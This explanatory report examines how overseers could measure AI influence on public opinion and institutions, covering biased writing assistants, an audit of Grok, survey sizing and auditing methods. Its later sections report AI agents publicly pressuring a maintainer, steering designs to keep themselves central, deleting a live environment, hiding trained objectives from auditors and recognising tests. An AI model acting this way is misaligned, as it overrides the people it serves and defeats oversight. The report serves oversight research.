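These results are more consistent with the autocomplete experiments than they first appear. The open conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about as far as autocomplete did. Both figures come from people who were concentrating on the topic. To estimate the effect on a whole public, an overseer also has to know how often people do this. If a tenth of the population wrote about an issue with a biased assistant, and each of them moved by 0.36 standard deviations, the average shift would be 0.036 standard deviations, before any of the effect faded.

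Velez and colleagues had reason to expect a larger effect than a real operator would get, because they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to persuade. Biased search answers might have a larger effect, because the user has asked about the subject. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), biased answers strongly affected opinions of ranked-choice voting, a little-known election method, though less among people who had already heard of it. An overseer might therefore look first at obscure policies, such as rules for inspecting AI suppliers, which many people will first encounter in an AI's answer.

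### What readers see

A biased writing tool also affects people who never use it, because they read what its users publish. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain wrote political paragraphs by themselves and then corrected an AI's version until it reflected their view. Other people, who didn't know that AI was involved, read both versions. They rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when AI had helped.

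Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet they edited the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases. Warnings made no reliable difference here either. Other readers found the AI paragraphs more persuasive, but only where the AI had noticeably changed how the writer came across. Human review is therefore a weak safeguard, even when the reviewer is the person whose opinion the paragraph is meant to express.

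Seeming more extreme is not a directional bias, since it can happen to both sides equally. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, looked for one by giving nine language models human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics. They told each model to draft or improve a social media post while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Their measurement had four steps:

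1. Five classifiers, each built on a different language model, scored the original text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The researchers combined the scores, giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers.
2. The same classifiers scored the AI's version.
3. The researchers subtracted the original score from the new one. A positive difference meant that the AI had moved the text towards "in favour".
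4. They averaged the differences for each topic with a statistical model that allowed for repeated use of the same posts and instructions.

The main analysis left out edited posts that switched sides, because a user would probably reject them. Even so, most models showed a consistent bias on most topics. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved posts in favour of feminism and legal abortion and against atheism. When improving a post, a model did not always lean the same way as when asked for its opinion. The models gave favourable opinions of atheism but tended to edit posts against it, so asking a chatbot for its opinion is a poor substitute for checking its edits.

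Some of the bias may come from models misunderstanding posts. One human post mocked alarm about melting ice and carried a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A model missed the sarcasm and rewrote it as a sincere call for climate action. The classifiers also make mistakes, and were about 82 per cent accurate on feminism. They may sometimes have read a friendlier tone as support, which human raters could check. But if a user publishes the edited post, readers will see the new meaning whether it came from bias or a misunderstanding.

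### How a small bias could spread

If one biased tool edits many people's posts, its effect could build up as they read and respond to one another. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises this possibility, and Tsirtsis and colleagues put it into mathematical form. They started with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists use to describe how people influence each other's opinions, and added an AI editor. Each person i updates their opinion in rounds:

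xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t)

- xᵢ(0) is the person's original opinion, between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and xᵢ(t + 1) is their opinion after the next round.
- λᵢ is stubbornness, the weight the person keeps on that original opinion. At 1 they would never change, and at 0 they would only follow others.
- Wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1.
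- yⱼ(t) is the opinion that person j appears to hold after the AI has edited their post. The symbol Σⱼ means adding up over everyone whom person i reads.

In the simplest version, the AI turns a writer's opinion x into y = mx + (1 − m)ν, where m is how much of the opinion remains after the edit and ν is the neutral point. The AI leaves an opinion at ν unchanged and pulls every other opinion towards it. The effect is like giving everyone an extra acquaintance who never changes their mind.

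Now suppose that everyone is equally stubborn and that each person has as much total influence on others as others have on them. When we average over the whole population, the individual weights cancel out. If A₀ is the original average and A is the average once it has stopped changing, then:

A = λA₀ + (1 − λ)[mA + (1 − m)ν]

Collecting the terms in A gives:

A[λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] = λA₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν

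Subtracting A₀ then gives the shift:

A − A₀ = (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × (1 − m)(ν − A₀)

The last part, (1 − m)(ν − A₀), is the one-off bias, or how far a single round of editing would move the average post. Everything before it is the amplification factor.

For example, suppose a population has a stubbornness of 0.3 and an average opinion of 0.5, and the AI keeps 0.8 of each opinion and has a neutral point of 0.7. The one-off bias is (1 − 0.8) × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. The amplification factor is 0.7 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.7 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.59, so the lasting shift is about 0.064. The average opinion goes from 0.5 to 0.528 after one round and 0.544 after two, and settles near 0.564.

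The factor is above 1 only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. With stubbornness of 0.6 instead of 0.3, the factor would be about 0.59 and the shift would be 0.024, less than the one-off bias. Stubborn people reduce the effect because they keep returning to their first opinion.

In this model, the shift also lasts only while the editor is in use. If the platform removed it, the average would drift back to 0.5, because everyone keeps part of their original opinion. Real people may forget or replace their original opinions, and then removing the editor would not restore them.

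Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real social networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter users, with edits based on Gemma's actual behaviour. In the most extreme case, where 60 per cent of users had AI edit everything they expressed, the final shift in opinion on abortion was 8.9 times the one-off bias. The simulated users' opinions and stubbornness were invented, and nobody has measured amplification like this in a real population. In the simplified formula, the amplification factor cannot exceed (1 − λ) ÷ λ, which is about 2.3 when stubbornness (λ) is 0.3. A factor near 9 would require stubbornness of about 0.1, meaning that people give nine-tenths of the weight to others' opinions.

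The model also assumes that people respond to every post they read, but Velez and colleagues found that brief mentions had little effect. The lasting shift also depends on how many people use the editor. If only a tenth of the people in the worked example used it, and they were spread evenly through the network, the shift would be about 0.009. The model shows which quantities an overseer should measure, but it does not supply their values.

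### The audit of X

Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined a real product, the "Explain this post" button on the social network X, which uses the AI system Grok to add context. X had published the instructions behind the feature, so the researchers could run them through Grok themselves. They generated five explanations for each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Each explanation had three points, and another AI model, GPT-5.4, sorted the resulting 1,170 claims by stance.

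When a post was pro-choice, 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported it and 10 per cent opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and 4 per cent opposed it. In the researchers' statistical model, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95 per cent interval from 9 to 38.

They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Most of the bias came from the third, an instruction for Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid to say unpopular things.) Without this guideline, neither of the two biases they measured was statistically significant.

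This is unusually good evidence of causation, because the researchers changed one sentence and the output changed. It does not show that X wanted a pro-life bias, since the guideline never mentions abortion and its writer may have had other topics in mind. The audit covered only one issue, used posts from 2016 and relied on an AI judge. It measured Grok's explanations, so whether they changed any reader's mind about abortion is unknown.

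### What could an overseer prove?

To blame an AI system for a change in public opinion, an overseer needs separate evidence that the system's output was slanted, that people saw it, and that they would have thought differently without it.

Repeated audits are the cheapest way to show that a chatbot is slanted. The auditor sends the same prompts every week, several times each because the answers vary, and looks for sudden changes. The hidden instructions in the basic-income experiment would have been easy to catch this way. When the researchers tried them on 100 opening messages from real users, the chatbot brought up basic income in 30 per cent of conversations when told to argue for the policy and 23 per cent when told to argue against it. Without the instructions, it almost never argued either side. An audit using a hundred well-chosen prompts could therefore reveal a slant that a survey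 of 2,566 people could barely detect.

But an auditor's test accounts need a history and known opinions. That chatbot argued against whatever each user believed, so an auditor with a blank account might have seen nothing, or seen arguments on both sides that cancelled out. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tested 13 AI assistants in five-turn conversations with simulated users. Some users asked for the assistant's opinion, while others argued for one side. The typical assistant echoed the user on 50 per cent of topics when asked directly, and on 79 per cent during an argument. An assistant like that may harden opinions on both sides without moving the average.

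Audits should therefore include editing tasks and long conversations as well as direct questions. The auditor should also fix the prompts and scoring rules in advance, because among hundreds of topics a few will appear to move by chance.

A panel survey asks the same people for their opinions repeatedly. Suppose support for inspecting AI suppliers falls from 60 to 54 per cent among chatbot users and from 58 to 55 per cent among everyone else. The extra 3-point fall among users is a better estimate of the chatbot's effect than the whole 6-point fall, but it is right only if support would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. Linking the survey to records of what respondents saw would help, though it raises privacy problems and requires their consent.

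A staggered release gives stronger evidence because people who have a feature can be compared with people who don't have it yet. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used this method in *The Fox News Effect* (2007). Cable companies added the conservative channel Fox News in some American towns before others, and between 1996 and 2000 the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had it. The comparison works if the companies did not choose towns that were already becoming more Republican, which DellaVigna and Kaplan checked as well as they could. AI companies often release a feature to a whole country on one day, so this comparison can't be made.

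The best test is to release the AI system to users in random order and compare the opinions of those who have it with those who don't yet. Technology companies already test new features on randomly chosen users, so adding an opinion survey would be fairly easy. In 2020 Meta let outside researchers change some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months around the US election, and political attitudes hardly changed. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its normal feed during the study to reduce misinformation, so the comparison group was not seeing the usual product. An overseer running a similar test would need a dated record of every change the company made.

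Randomising individual users can also underestimate the feature's effect. If AI-edited posts influence the people who read them, users without the feature will change too, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Releasing the feature to whole towns or online communities would capture more of this influence, but it needs a larger sample because people in the same community tend to have similar opinions.

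### How many people would a survey need?

Small effects require very large surveys. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the shift in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. For a shift of 0.02, this gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0004 = 39,200.

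| Shift to detect (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.36, as after one open conversation | about 120 |
| 0.10 | about 1,600 |
| 0.034, as after eight weeks of hidden persuasion | about 13,600 |
| 0.02 | about 39,200 |

On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a shift of 0.02 standard deviations equals one percentage point, which is enough to decide a close election. A change would have to be at least about six points for two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

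Surveying people before the change as well as after it makes small shifts much easier to detect. Velez and colleagues had up to six earlier answers from each person, which accounted for much of the variation in the final ones. At their level of precision, detecting a shift of 0.02 would take about 8,000 people in each group instead of 39,000. But the overseer has to start the panel before knowing which issue will matter. The advantage is also easy to lose, because if only half the people offered a feature use it, the average effect halves and the survey needs four times as many people.

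### News, self-selection and models that lean the same way

A larger sample does not help if the comparison is wrong. Suppose a wave of layoffs makes people more anxious about work, so they ask chatbots for career advice and also become more sympathetic to a basic income. Chatbot use and support for the policy would rise together even if no chatbot ever mentioned basic income. Surveying a million people would only give a more precise estimate of that correlation.

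People also choose which AI system to use and what to ask it. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that only about half a per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting. People who have these conversations are probably more interested in politics than most, and people interested in politics tend to have firmer opinions. If they differ from other users, that may be because of who they are. Someone may also pick a chatbot because it already agrees with them.

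Even if an overseer can show that AI use changed public opinion, they may not be able to tell which company's system was responsible. Tsirtsis and colleagues found broadly similar biases in models from different developers, possibly because the developers train on much of the same internet text. Röttger and colleagues compared Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek and found no case where two of them significantly distorted readers' impressions in opposite directions. If every popular assistant leans the same way, a person who switches products is influenced in much the same way, and comparing one company's users with another's will reveal little difference. People who use none of these products would be a better comparison group, but there may be too few of them left.

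A shift in public opinion is easier to trace to an AI system when that system changes suddenly and the others do not. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. An auditor could date such a change to the day and compare Grok's users with other people before and after it. Tracing a shift is harder when every major model has had the same bias since its release, because there is no date of change to use for the comparison.

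### When people change their minds for good reasons

Even if an overseer overcame all of these obstacles and proved that an AI system had moved public opinion, that would not prove manipulation. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the researchers told ChatGPT to be truthful and to argue for the view that most academic economists hold. Among people who received no warning, 34 per cent completely gave up their economic misconception after talking to it. One of the misconceptions was that tax cuts pay for themselves. If millions of people stopped believing this after asking a chatbot, the polls would move in one direction, most likely because those people had learned something.

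An overseer therefore has to judge what the system said separately from how far opinion moved. For factual questions, independent experts could check a sample of the system's claims without knowing which side the claims helped. They should look for omissions as well as errors. In a trial before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to present only the benefits of social media for mental health. Its users became less likely than people who had heard both sides to say that scientists consider social media harmful. A smaller difference remained eight weeks later. A chatbot could produce that result using only true statements.

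People can agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether abortion should be legal, so fact-checking cannot settle such questions. The overseer can instead test whether an AI system treats both sides equally, as the audit of X did by comparing Grok's support for pro-life and pro-choice posts. Equal support is not always the right standard, because one side's posts in the sample may contain more false claims. But if a company cannot explain why its system helps one side more than the other, the overseer has good reason to ask for the system's instructions and test results, even if polls show no change in public opinion.

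## What if the influence belongs to the AI system itself?

The audit of X traced most of Grok's bias to a guideline that a person had written. An AI system might also favour an outcome that nobody chose, such as its own continued use. If such a bias had weakened the inspection bill, an auditor would have to study both the system and the people who check its work.

### How an authorised system gains influence

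An AI system that already has an account can gain influence without breaking in. Its role usually grows because it does its first job well, as happened in the benefits office. Staff then check its work less closely. A caseworker who once checked 20 letters a day and now checks 60 has a third of the time for each, and after months of good drafts she sees little reason to read carefully. The office also redesigns its forms around the system's categories, and it may ask managers to give written reasons for overruling the system but not for accepting its advice.

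*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern institutional compromise. In the paper's model, an organisation gives an AI agent (a system that can plan and act with little supervision) access to powerful systems for economic or political reasons. The agent then exploits or mishandles that access and causes significant harm. Current AI systems already have the abilities this requires, but they have not fully shown those needed for the paper's contrasting scenario, in which an agent escapes its developer and gathers money and computing power.

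The main example is an imaginary defence ministry that buys an AI system to manage its supply chains. The ministry is in a hurry and does little adversarial testing. It gives the system access to inventories, purchasing, transport and budgets. The system pursues its efficiency targets aggressively, reroutes supplies according to its own threat assessments and buys things commanders did not intend to buy. When officers question it, its explanations satisfy them but obscure how much it is deciding. After six months, they can hardly override it without disrupting operations. The ministry discovers the damage only when fighting starts and forward positions run short of supplies.

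Bollinger and colleagues describe the system in this story as trying to succeed at its assigned task, and nothing in the story requires it to seek power. They adapted the Diamond Model, which cybersecurity analysts use to describe an attacker's capabilities, infrastructure and victims, but acknowledge that it fits awkwardly here. Nobody broke in, there may never be a single incident to investigate, and the victim is also the operator.

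*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a similar situation as a narrower case of gradual disempowerment. Officials keep signing decisions, but machine-run infrastructure determines which policies are feasible. In the ministry, a general could still approve every shipment, choosing from a list the system had drawn up.

Bollinger and colleagues' real example is less convincing. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix, but it deleted and rebuilt a live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. This shows that an authorised system can do harm without any intrusion. But a slow change in who makes an institution's decisions might not interrupt anything, which would make it harder to notice than an outage.

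The research behind the model is also thin. A small team spent twelve weeks reviewing literature and conducting 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, open-source investigation and AI safety. The researchers say nobody has validated their framework on a real case, because nobody has confirmed one. For now, an overseer should treat it as a list of plausible things to check.

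### What outsiders can and cannot see

Several of the proposed indicators are in public records. Bollinger and colleagues would look for purchasing that shifts towards fewer suppliers, budgets that diverge from an institution's stated strategy, contract changes that keep expanding what a system is used for, and results that do not match official aims. They would also watch for executives who stop saying "AI-assisted" and start saying "AI-driven", and for job advertisements that suggest cuts to safety staff. Some of these records go back decades, so they can provide a baseline.

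The researchers rate such records as easy to obtain but only moderately useful for detection. That seems right, because each sign has an ordinary explanation. A ministry may use fewer suppliers because one offered a discount, and a press office may write "AI-driven" because it sounds modern.

As Bollinger and colleagues admit, the most telling evidence is inside the institution. Outsiders cannot see whether the system's recommendations depart from what commanders want, whether it now makes decisions outside its original remit, or whether its explanations hold up under close examination. An audit office with access to the files could check the second fairly easily by comparing the decisions the system was originally authorised to make with those it made last month. The interviews also suggested that operators gradually lose track of what an agent has done and give it authority they never meant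 to give. An overseer therefore needs to observe how staff respond to the system as well as what it does.

Access is hardest to get when the institution is an AI developer. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to go first into internal deployment, where only the company that built a system can use it. They found very little public information about how companies use systems this way. Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI when they wrote, and that share has grown since. If such a system influenced how its developer trained or tested the next one, there would be no contract to inspect and no outside customer to complain.

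Developers tightened their security after AI agents escaped test environments and reached real systems in the summer of 2026. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not improved as quickly. Containment would do little about the ministry's logistics system, because that system never leaves the network it is supposed to use.

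### What the Loss of Control Observatory has counted

Some evidence comes from users who post online about their own AI systems' misbehaviour. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects these posts from X. In *Scheming in the wild*, its researchers Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what an AI system's developers or users intend. They also count related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

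Between October 2025 and March 2026, researchers gathered about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a conversation. An inexpensive AI model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420 shared transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored 5 or more and merged those about the same event, leaving 698 incidents.

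The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold and general complaints about AI rose 1.3-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Heavier use might explain it, since several popular coding agents came out during those months. If people gave agents five times as much work, incidents would rise about fivefold even if agents misbehaved at the same rate. Calculating that rate would require the total number of interactions, including uneventful ones, which can't be determined from posts on X.

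Later counts have both fallen and risen. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. If the method stayed the same, June's count was well below the 319 recorded in the month to 12 March. Eastern Eye (2026) gives a total of more than 1,600 for 2026 and says most of the reports came from software developers.

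Most of the original incidents were minor. Of the 698, 516 received the lowest qualifying score, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The incident that scored 8 involved Matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected an agent's code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and prejudice. The incident was serious, but the agent was publicly trying to change someone's decision, which is almost the opposite of influence that makes no demands.

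In a less dramatic but more relevant case, an agent recommended a technical design that would have kept it as the central coordinator. When the user challenged this, the agent admitted to a "control bias" and said the design was not technically necessary. If agents often give such advice, they could become hard to remove even if no one decided to depend on them. But the admission is weak evidence, because chatbots often agree with users who argue with them.

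The scoring seems fairly reliable. On 52 test posts, Claude agreed with two human experts' consensus slightly more closely than the experts had agreed with each other. But this agreement cannot prove that a screenshot is genuine, or that an agent deleted a file for any reason other than misunderstanding the request.

The database also includes only incidents that a user noticed, thought worth reporting and was free to publish. A caseworker cannot post a claimant's file on X, and she would have no reason to complain about a recommendation that seemed sensible. The Observatory is therefore likely to miss the kind of influence that might arise in the benefits office, so the lack of such cases in its data should not reassure anyone.

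### Do reviewers still catch mistakes?

If an office starts correcting fewer of its AI system's drafts, the system may have improved or the staff may have become less careful, and the records of corrections would look the same in both cases. Suppose 10 per cent of drafts contain an error and caseworkers catch 80 per cent of those errors, so they correct 8 per cent of all drafts. That figure would fall to 3.2 per cent if only 4 per cent of drafts contained errors and caseworkers still caught 80 per cent of them (0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032). It would also fall to 3.2 per cent if the system's error rate stayed at 10 per cent but caseworkers caught only 32 per cent of the errors (0.10 × 0.32 = 0.032).

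An auditor can plant known errors to test whether people are checking an AI system's decisions or merely approving them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, proposes sending human overseers examples they should flag and seeing whether they do. It also notes that figures on AI adoption do not separate uses that give people more control from uses that leave them "rubber-stamping" an AI's decisions.

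The post only proposes a test, but medical researchers have run a similar one. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group dropped from 82 to about 45 per cent.

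In the benefits office, an auditor could slip faulty drafts into the normal queue and stop any that caseworkers missed from reaching a claimant. Suppose caseworkers caught 84 of 100 planted errors in the first year and 61 of 100 in the third. The fall of 23 percentage points would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

That result could still reflect tiredness or a heavier workload. To find out whether staff defer to the AI in particular, the auditor could show some caseworkers the same errors in drafts labelled as a colleague's work. If caseworkers caught 80 per cent of the errors in drafts labelled as a colleague's and 60 per cent in those labelled as the system's, the difference would measure their extra trust in the system. Some of the planted errors should also concern the system's own role, such as an unnecessary clause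 in a draft procedure that lets the system close appeals without review.

The auditor should plant errors sparingly, because people find things more easily when they meet them often. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. An auditor who put an error in every tenth letter could make the caseworkers look more alert than they normally are.

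A reply to the post on disempowerment argues that planted errors tend to be ones an auditor can foresee, and that they miss failures caused by an institution's incentives. A caseworker may spot and report a mistake, but a manager may ignore the report for fear of liability or take months to respond. The test should therefore follow each report until someone acts on it.

The post also suggests that people have less power over a system if they cannot predict what it will do. An office could easily test this by asking caseworkers to write down how they expect the system to sort an appeal before they see its answer. If their predictions got worse each year, they would be losing their understanding of the system even if the office's output stayed high.

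### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Testing the staff will not reveal whether someone has trained the system to favour a particular person, company or country. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say a model has a secret loyalty if it persistently works towards an attacker's goals in many situations. They worry mainly about foreign governments, insiders and terrorists, but an operator could also train its own product to serve the operator's interests without telling customers. They consider political bias the easiest kind of tampering to find, since standard tests should reveal it. They consider sophisticated secret loyalties the most serious kind, and thought existing models lacked the abilities needed for one but might soon gain them.

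The stakes are high in government because so many officials use the same few models. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 per cent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also consider methods for auditing models still seriously underdeveloped.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how well auditors can find a model's hidden aim. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automatic scoring that developers use to train chatbots, and not to reveal that it was doing so. For example, the model would add chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, as if the scoring favoured it. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model, and three found it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data,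 and the team without them failed. An overseer with an ordinary customer account would be in much the same position as that team.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of an open-weight model and trained each behaviour in four ways, which produced 56 models. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was scepticism about specific AI regulations, and a third was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

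An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned the models. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Using chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to complete, raised this to 58 per cent. On the group of models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all the tools was 22 per cent.

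The bias against AI regulation is the one most likely to affect the inspection bill. In one version of that model, the investigator found this bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, but in 15 of 16 with the same tool. Failing to find a bias by chatting with a model is therefore weak evidence that the bias is absent, so overseers need to know which tools an auditor used.

These success rates may overstate what an audit could do in practice. Ten guesses is generous, and because every model had a planted behaviour, the results do not show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. The researchers also warn that behaviour from short, narrow training may be easier to find than a tendency that developed more gradually. A more capable investigator than Haiku might do better. But models increasingly recognise tests, so an audit that finds nothing is weaker evidence that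 a model has no hidden behaviour.

### Do AI systems have goals?

Words such as "scheming" and "loyalty" suggest an AI system wants something. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which Bollinger and colleagues cite, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues object that AI safety researchers often use such language without enough evidence. They compare this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. Herbert Terrace, who led one of those projects, at first thought a chimpanzee called Nim was making sentences. When his team reviewed the videotapes, they found that Nim was often copying or responding to his teachers' signs. The agent that admitted to a "control bias" may likewise have followed its user's lead.

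Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment can encourage a model to play the villain, which is one reason they collected cases from ordinary use. They also concede that these cases do not clearly distinguish a system with a different goal from one that is bad at following instructions, but they expect incompetence to become a less plausible explanation as models improve.

The best argument for saying that an AI system has goals is that it helps people predict what the system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can reasonably say a chess computer wants to win if this is the best way to predict its moves, whatever is happening inside it. In one of the Observatory's cases, an agent that could not delete some files in one way found another. A simple malfunction would be less likely to produce such persistence. Even so, the agent may only have been trying to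 finish a coding task, as it was trained to do, which is a goal in Dennett's sense but very different from wanting power.

Bollinger and colleagues call an AI system a "threat actor" because the term gives analysts a familiar vocabulary, and they make no claim about machine intentions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warnings by where people have observed the behaviour. Level 0 means nobody has seen any indicators, level 1 means they have appeared only in research, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings on the same indicator. Analysts can use the scale without deciding whether AI systems have goals, but the institute's list of behaviours includes pursuing "unintended goals", which raises that question again.

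Other indicators don't require an answer to the question. Planting errors shows whether staff notice mistakes, and comparing the system's decisions with its original remit shows how far its role has grown. An auditor could also turn the "control bias" story into a test. Independent experts would write 200 pairs of office procedures that they considered equally good, with one procedure in each pair giving the AI system a larger role. The auditor would then ask the system to choose from each pair, varying which procedure came first. If it chose the larger role in 140 cases, or 70 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 64 to 76 per cent. The system would be favouring a larger role for itself, whether because of a goal, its training data or the supplier's instructions.

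Running the same test on a rival's model would help narrow down the cause. If both models preferred a larger role for AI in general, they might have learned this from similar training text. If the supplier's model preferred a larger role only for itself, the auditor would have more reason to examine how the supplier trained it.

Whether the system has something like a goal matters more when the supplier tries to remove the bias. If the bias is a habit tied to one kind of task, retraining the system on that task may be enough. If it works more like a goal, it may reappear when the office asks for something different, such as a staffing plan or comments on a bill. After the supplier reports a fix, the auditor should therefore test the system on tasks the supplier did not use in retraining.

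## How can weak signals be combined without constant false alarms?

An audit office couldn't run exit tests and plant errors in every agency that buys AI, so it would have to use indicators that are easy to collect, such as contract changes and lobbying reports, to decide where to look more closely. Each indicator is weak evidence. Combining several makes sense, but it often helps less than people expect.

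### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a government's agencies have 1,000 relationships with AI suppliers, and 10 of those relationships are heading for lock-in. An indicator catches 80 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 990. It produces 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, so only about 7 per cent of its flags are right.

The auditor then applies a second, equally accurate indicator to the 107 flagged relationships. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first indicator's, it flags on average 6.4 of the true cases and 9.9 of the false ones, so about 39 per cent of the remaining flags are right. Odds give the same result more quickly. They start at 10 to 990, and each flag multiplies them by eight, because a flag is eight times as likely when a relationship is heading for lock-in as when it is not (80 ÷ 10). After two flags the odds are 640 to 990, a probability of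 about 39 per cent.

Requiring both flags means missing 3.6 of the 10 real cases, instead of 2 with the first indicator alone. An auditor who followed up either flag would catch 9.6 of them, but would also have about 188 false alarms. The choice depends on what happens after a flag. If a first look takes two days, checking all 107 flags from the first indicator would take one auditor about a year, which seems worthwhile to find eight agencies in trouble. A public accusation would require a much higher probability that the flagged agency is in trouble.

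Nobody knows whether 10 real cases in 1,000 is the right starting figure. With 50, 30 per cent of the first indicator's flags would be right, and with only one, fewer than 1 per cent would be. An overseer can't look the figure up, because, as Moon and Boudreaux (2026) point out in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, no widely accepted metrics exist for how far AI has eroded human decision-making. But the overseer can make each flag more likely to be right by starting where lock-in is more likely, for instance with the Canadian organisations that relied on a single outside developer.

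An overseer that investigates only flagged agencies will also never learn how many cases it missed. It should examine some unflagged agencies at random, though in this example only 2 of the 893 are real cases, and a sample of 50 would probably include neither. Measuring how long each sampled agency takes to recover in an exit test would help, because every test adds information even if it finds no lock-in.

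### When two indicators make the same mistake

The 39 per cent figure depends on the two indicators being independent among healthy relationships, so that a false flag from one does not make a false flag from the other more likely. Lobbying, contracts and public opinion usually fail this condition because they share a cause. A fast-growing company hires lobbyists, wins contracts and becomes familiar to the public, whether or not any agency is stuck with it.

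Combining two signals can help much less when they tend to make the same mistakes, as medical screening shows. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives results for 1,309 patients in Oxford who took the same bowel cancer test twice. The first test was positive for 138 people, of whom 9, or about 7 per cent, had cancer. If the two tests had made unrelated mistakes, about 39 per cent of people with two positives would have had cancer. The real figure was 8 out of 71, or 11 per cent. Of the 129 people without cancer who tested positive the first time, 63 tested positive again.

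Repeating one test is an extreme case, and two different indicators should do better. To see how much better, let f be the share of healthy relationships that each indicator wrongly flags, s the share of real cases that it catches, and ρ the correlation between the two indicators' results within each group. Then:

- both indicators wrongly flag f² + ρf(1 − f) of the healthy relationships
- both indicators catch s² + ρs(1 − s) of the real cases

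With f = 0.1 and s = 0.8, the original example becomes:

| Correlation (ρ) | True double flags | False double flags | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 9.9 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 18.8 | 26% |
| 0.25 | 6.8 | 32.2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 54.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 8.0 | 99.0 | 7% |

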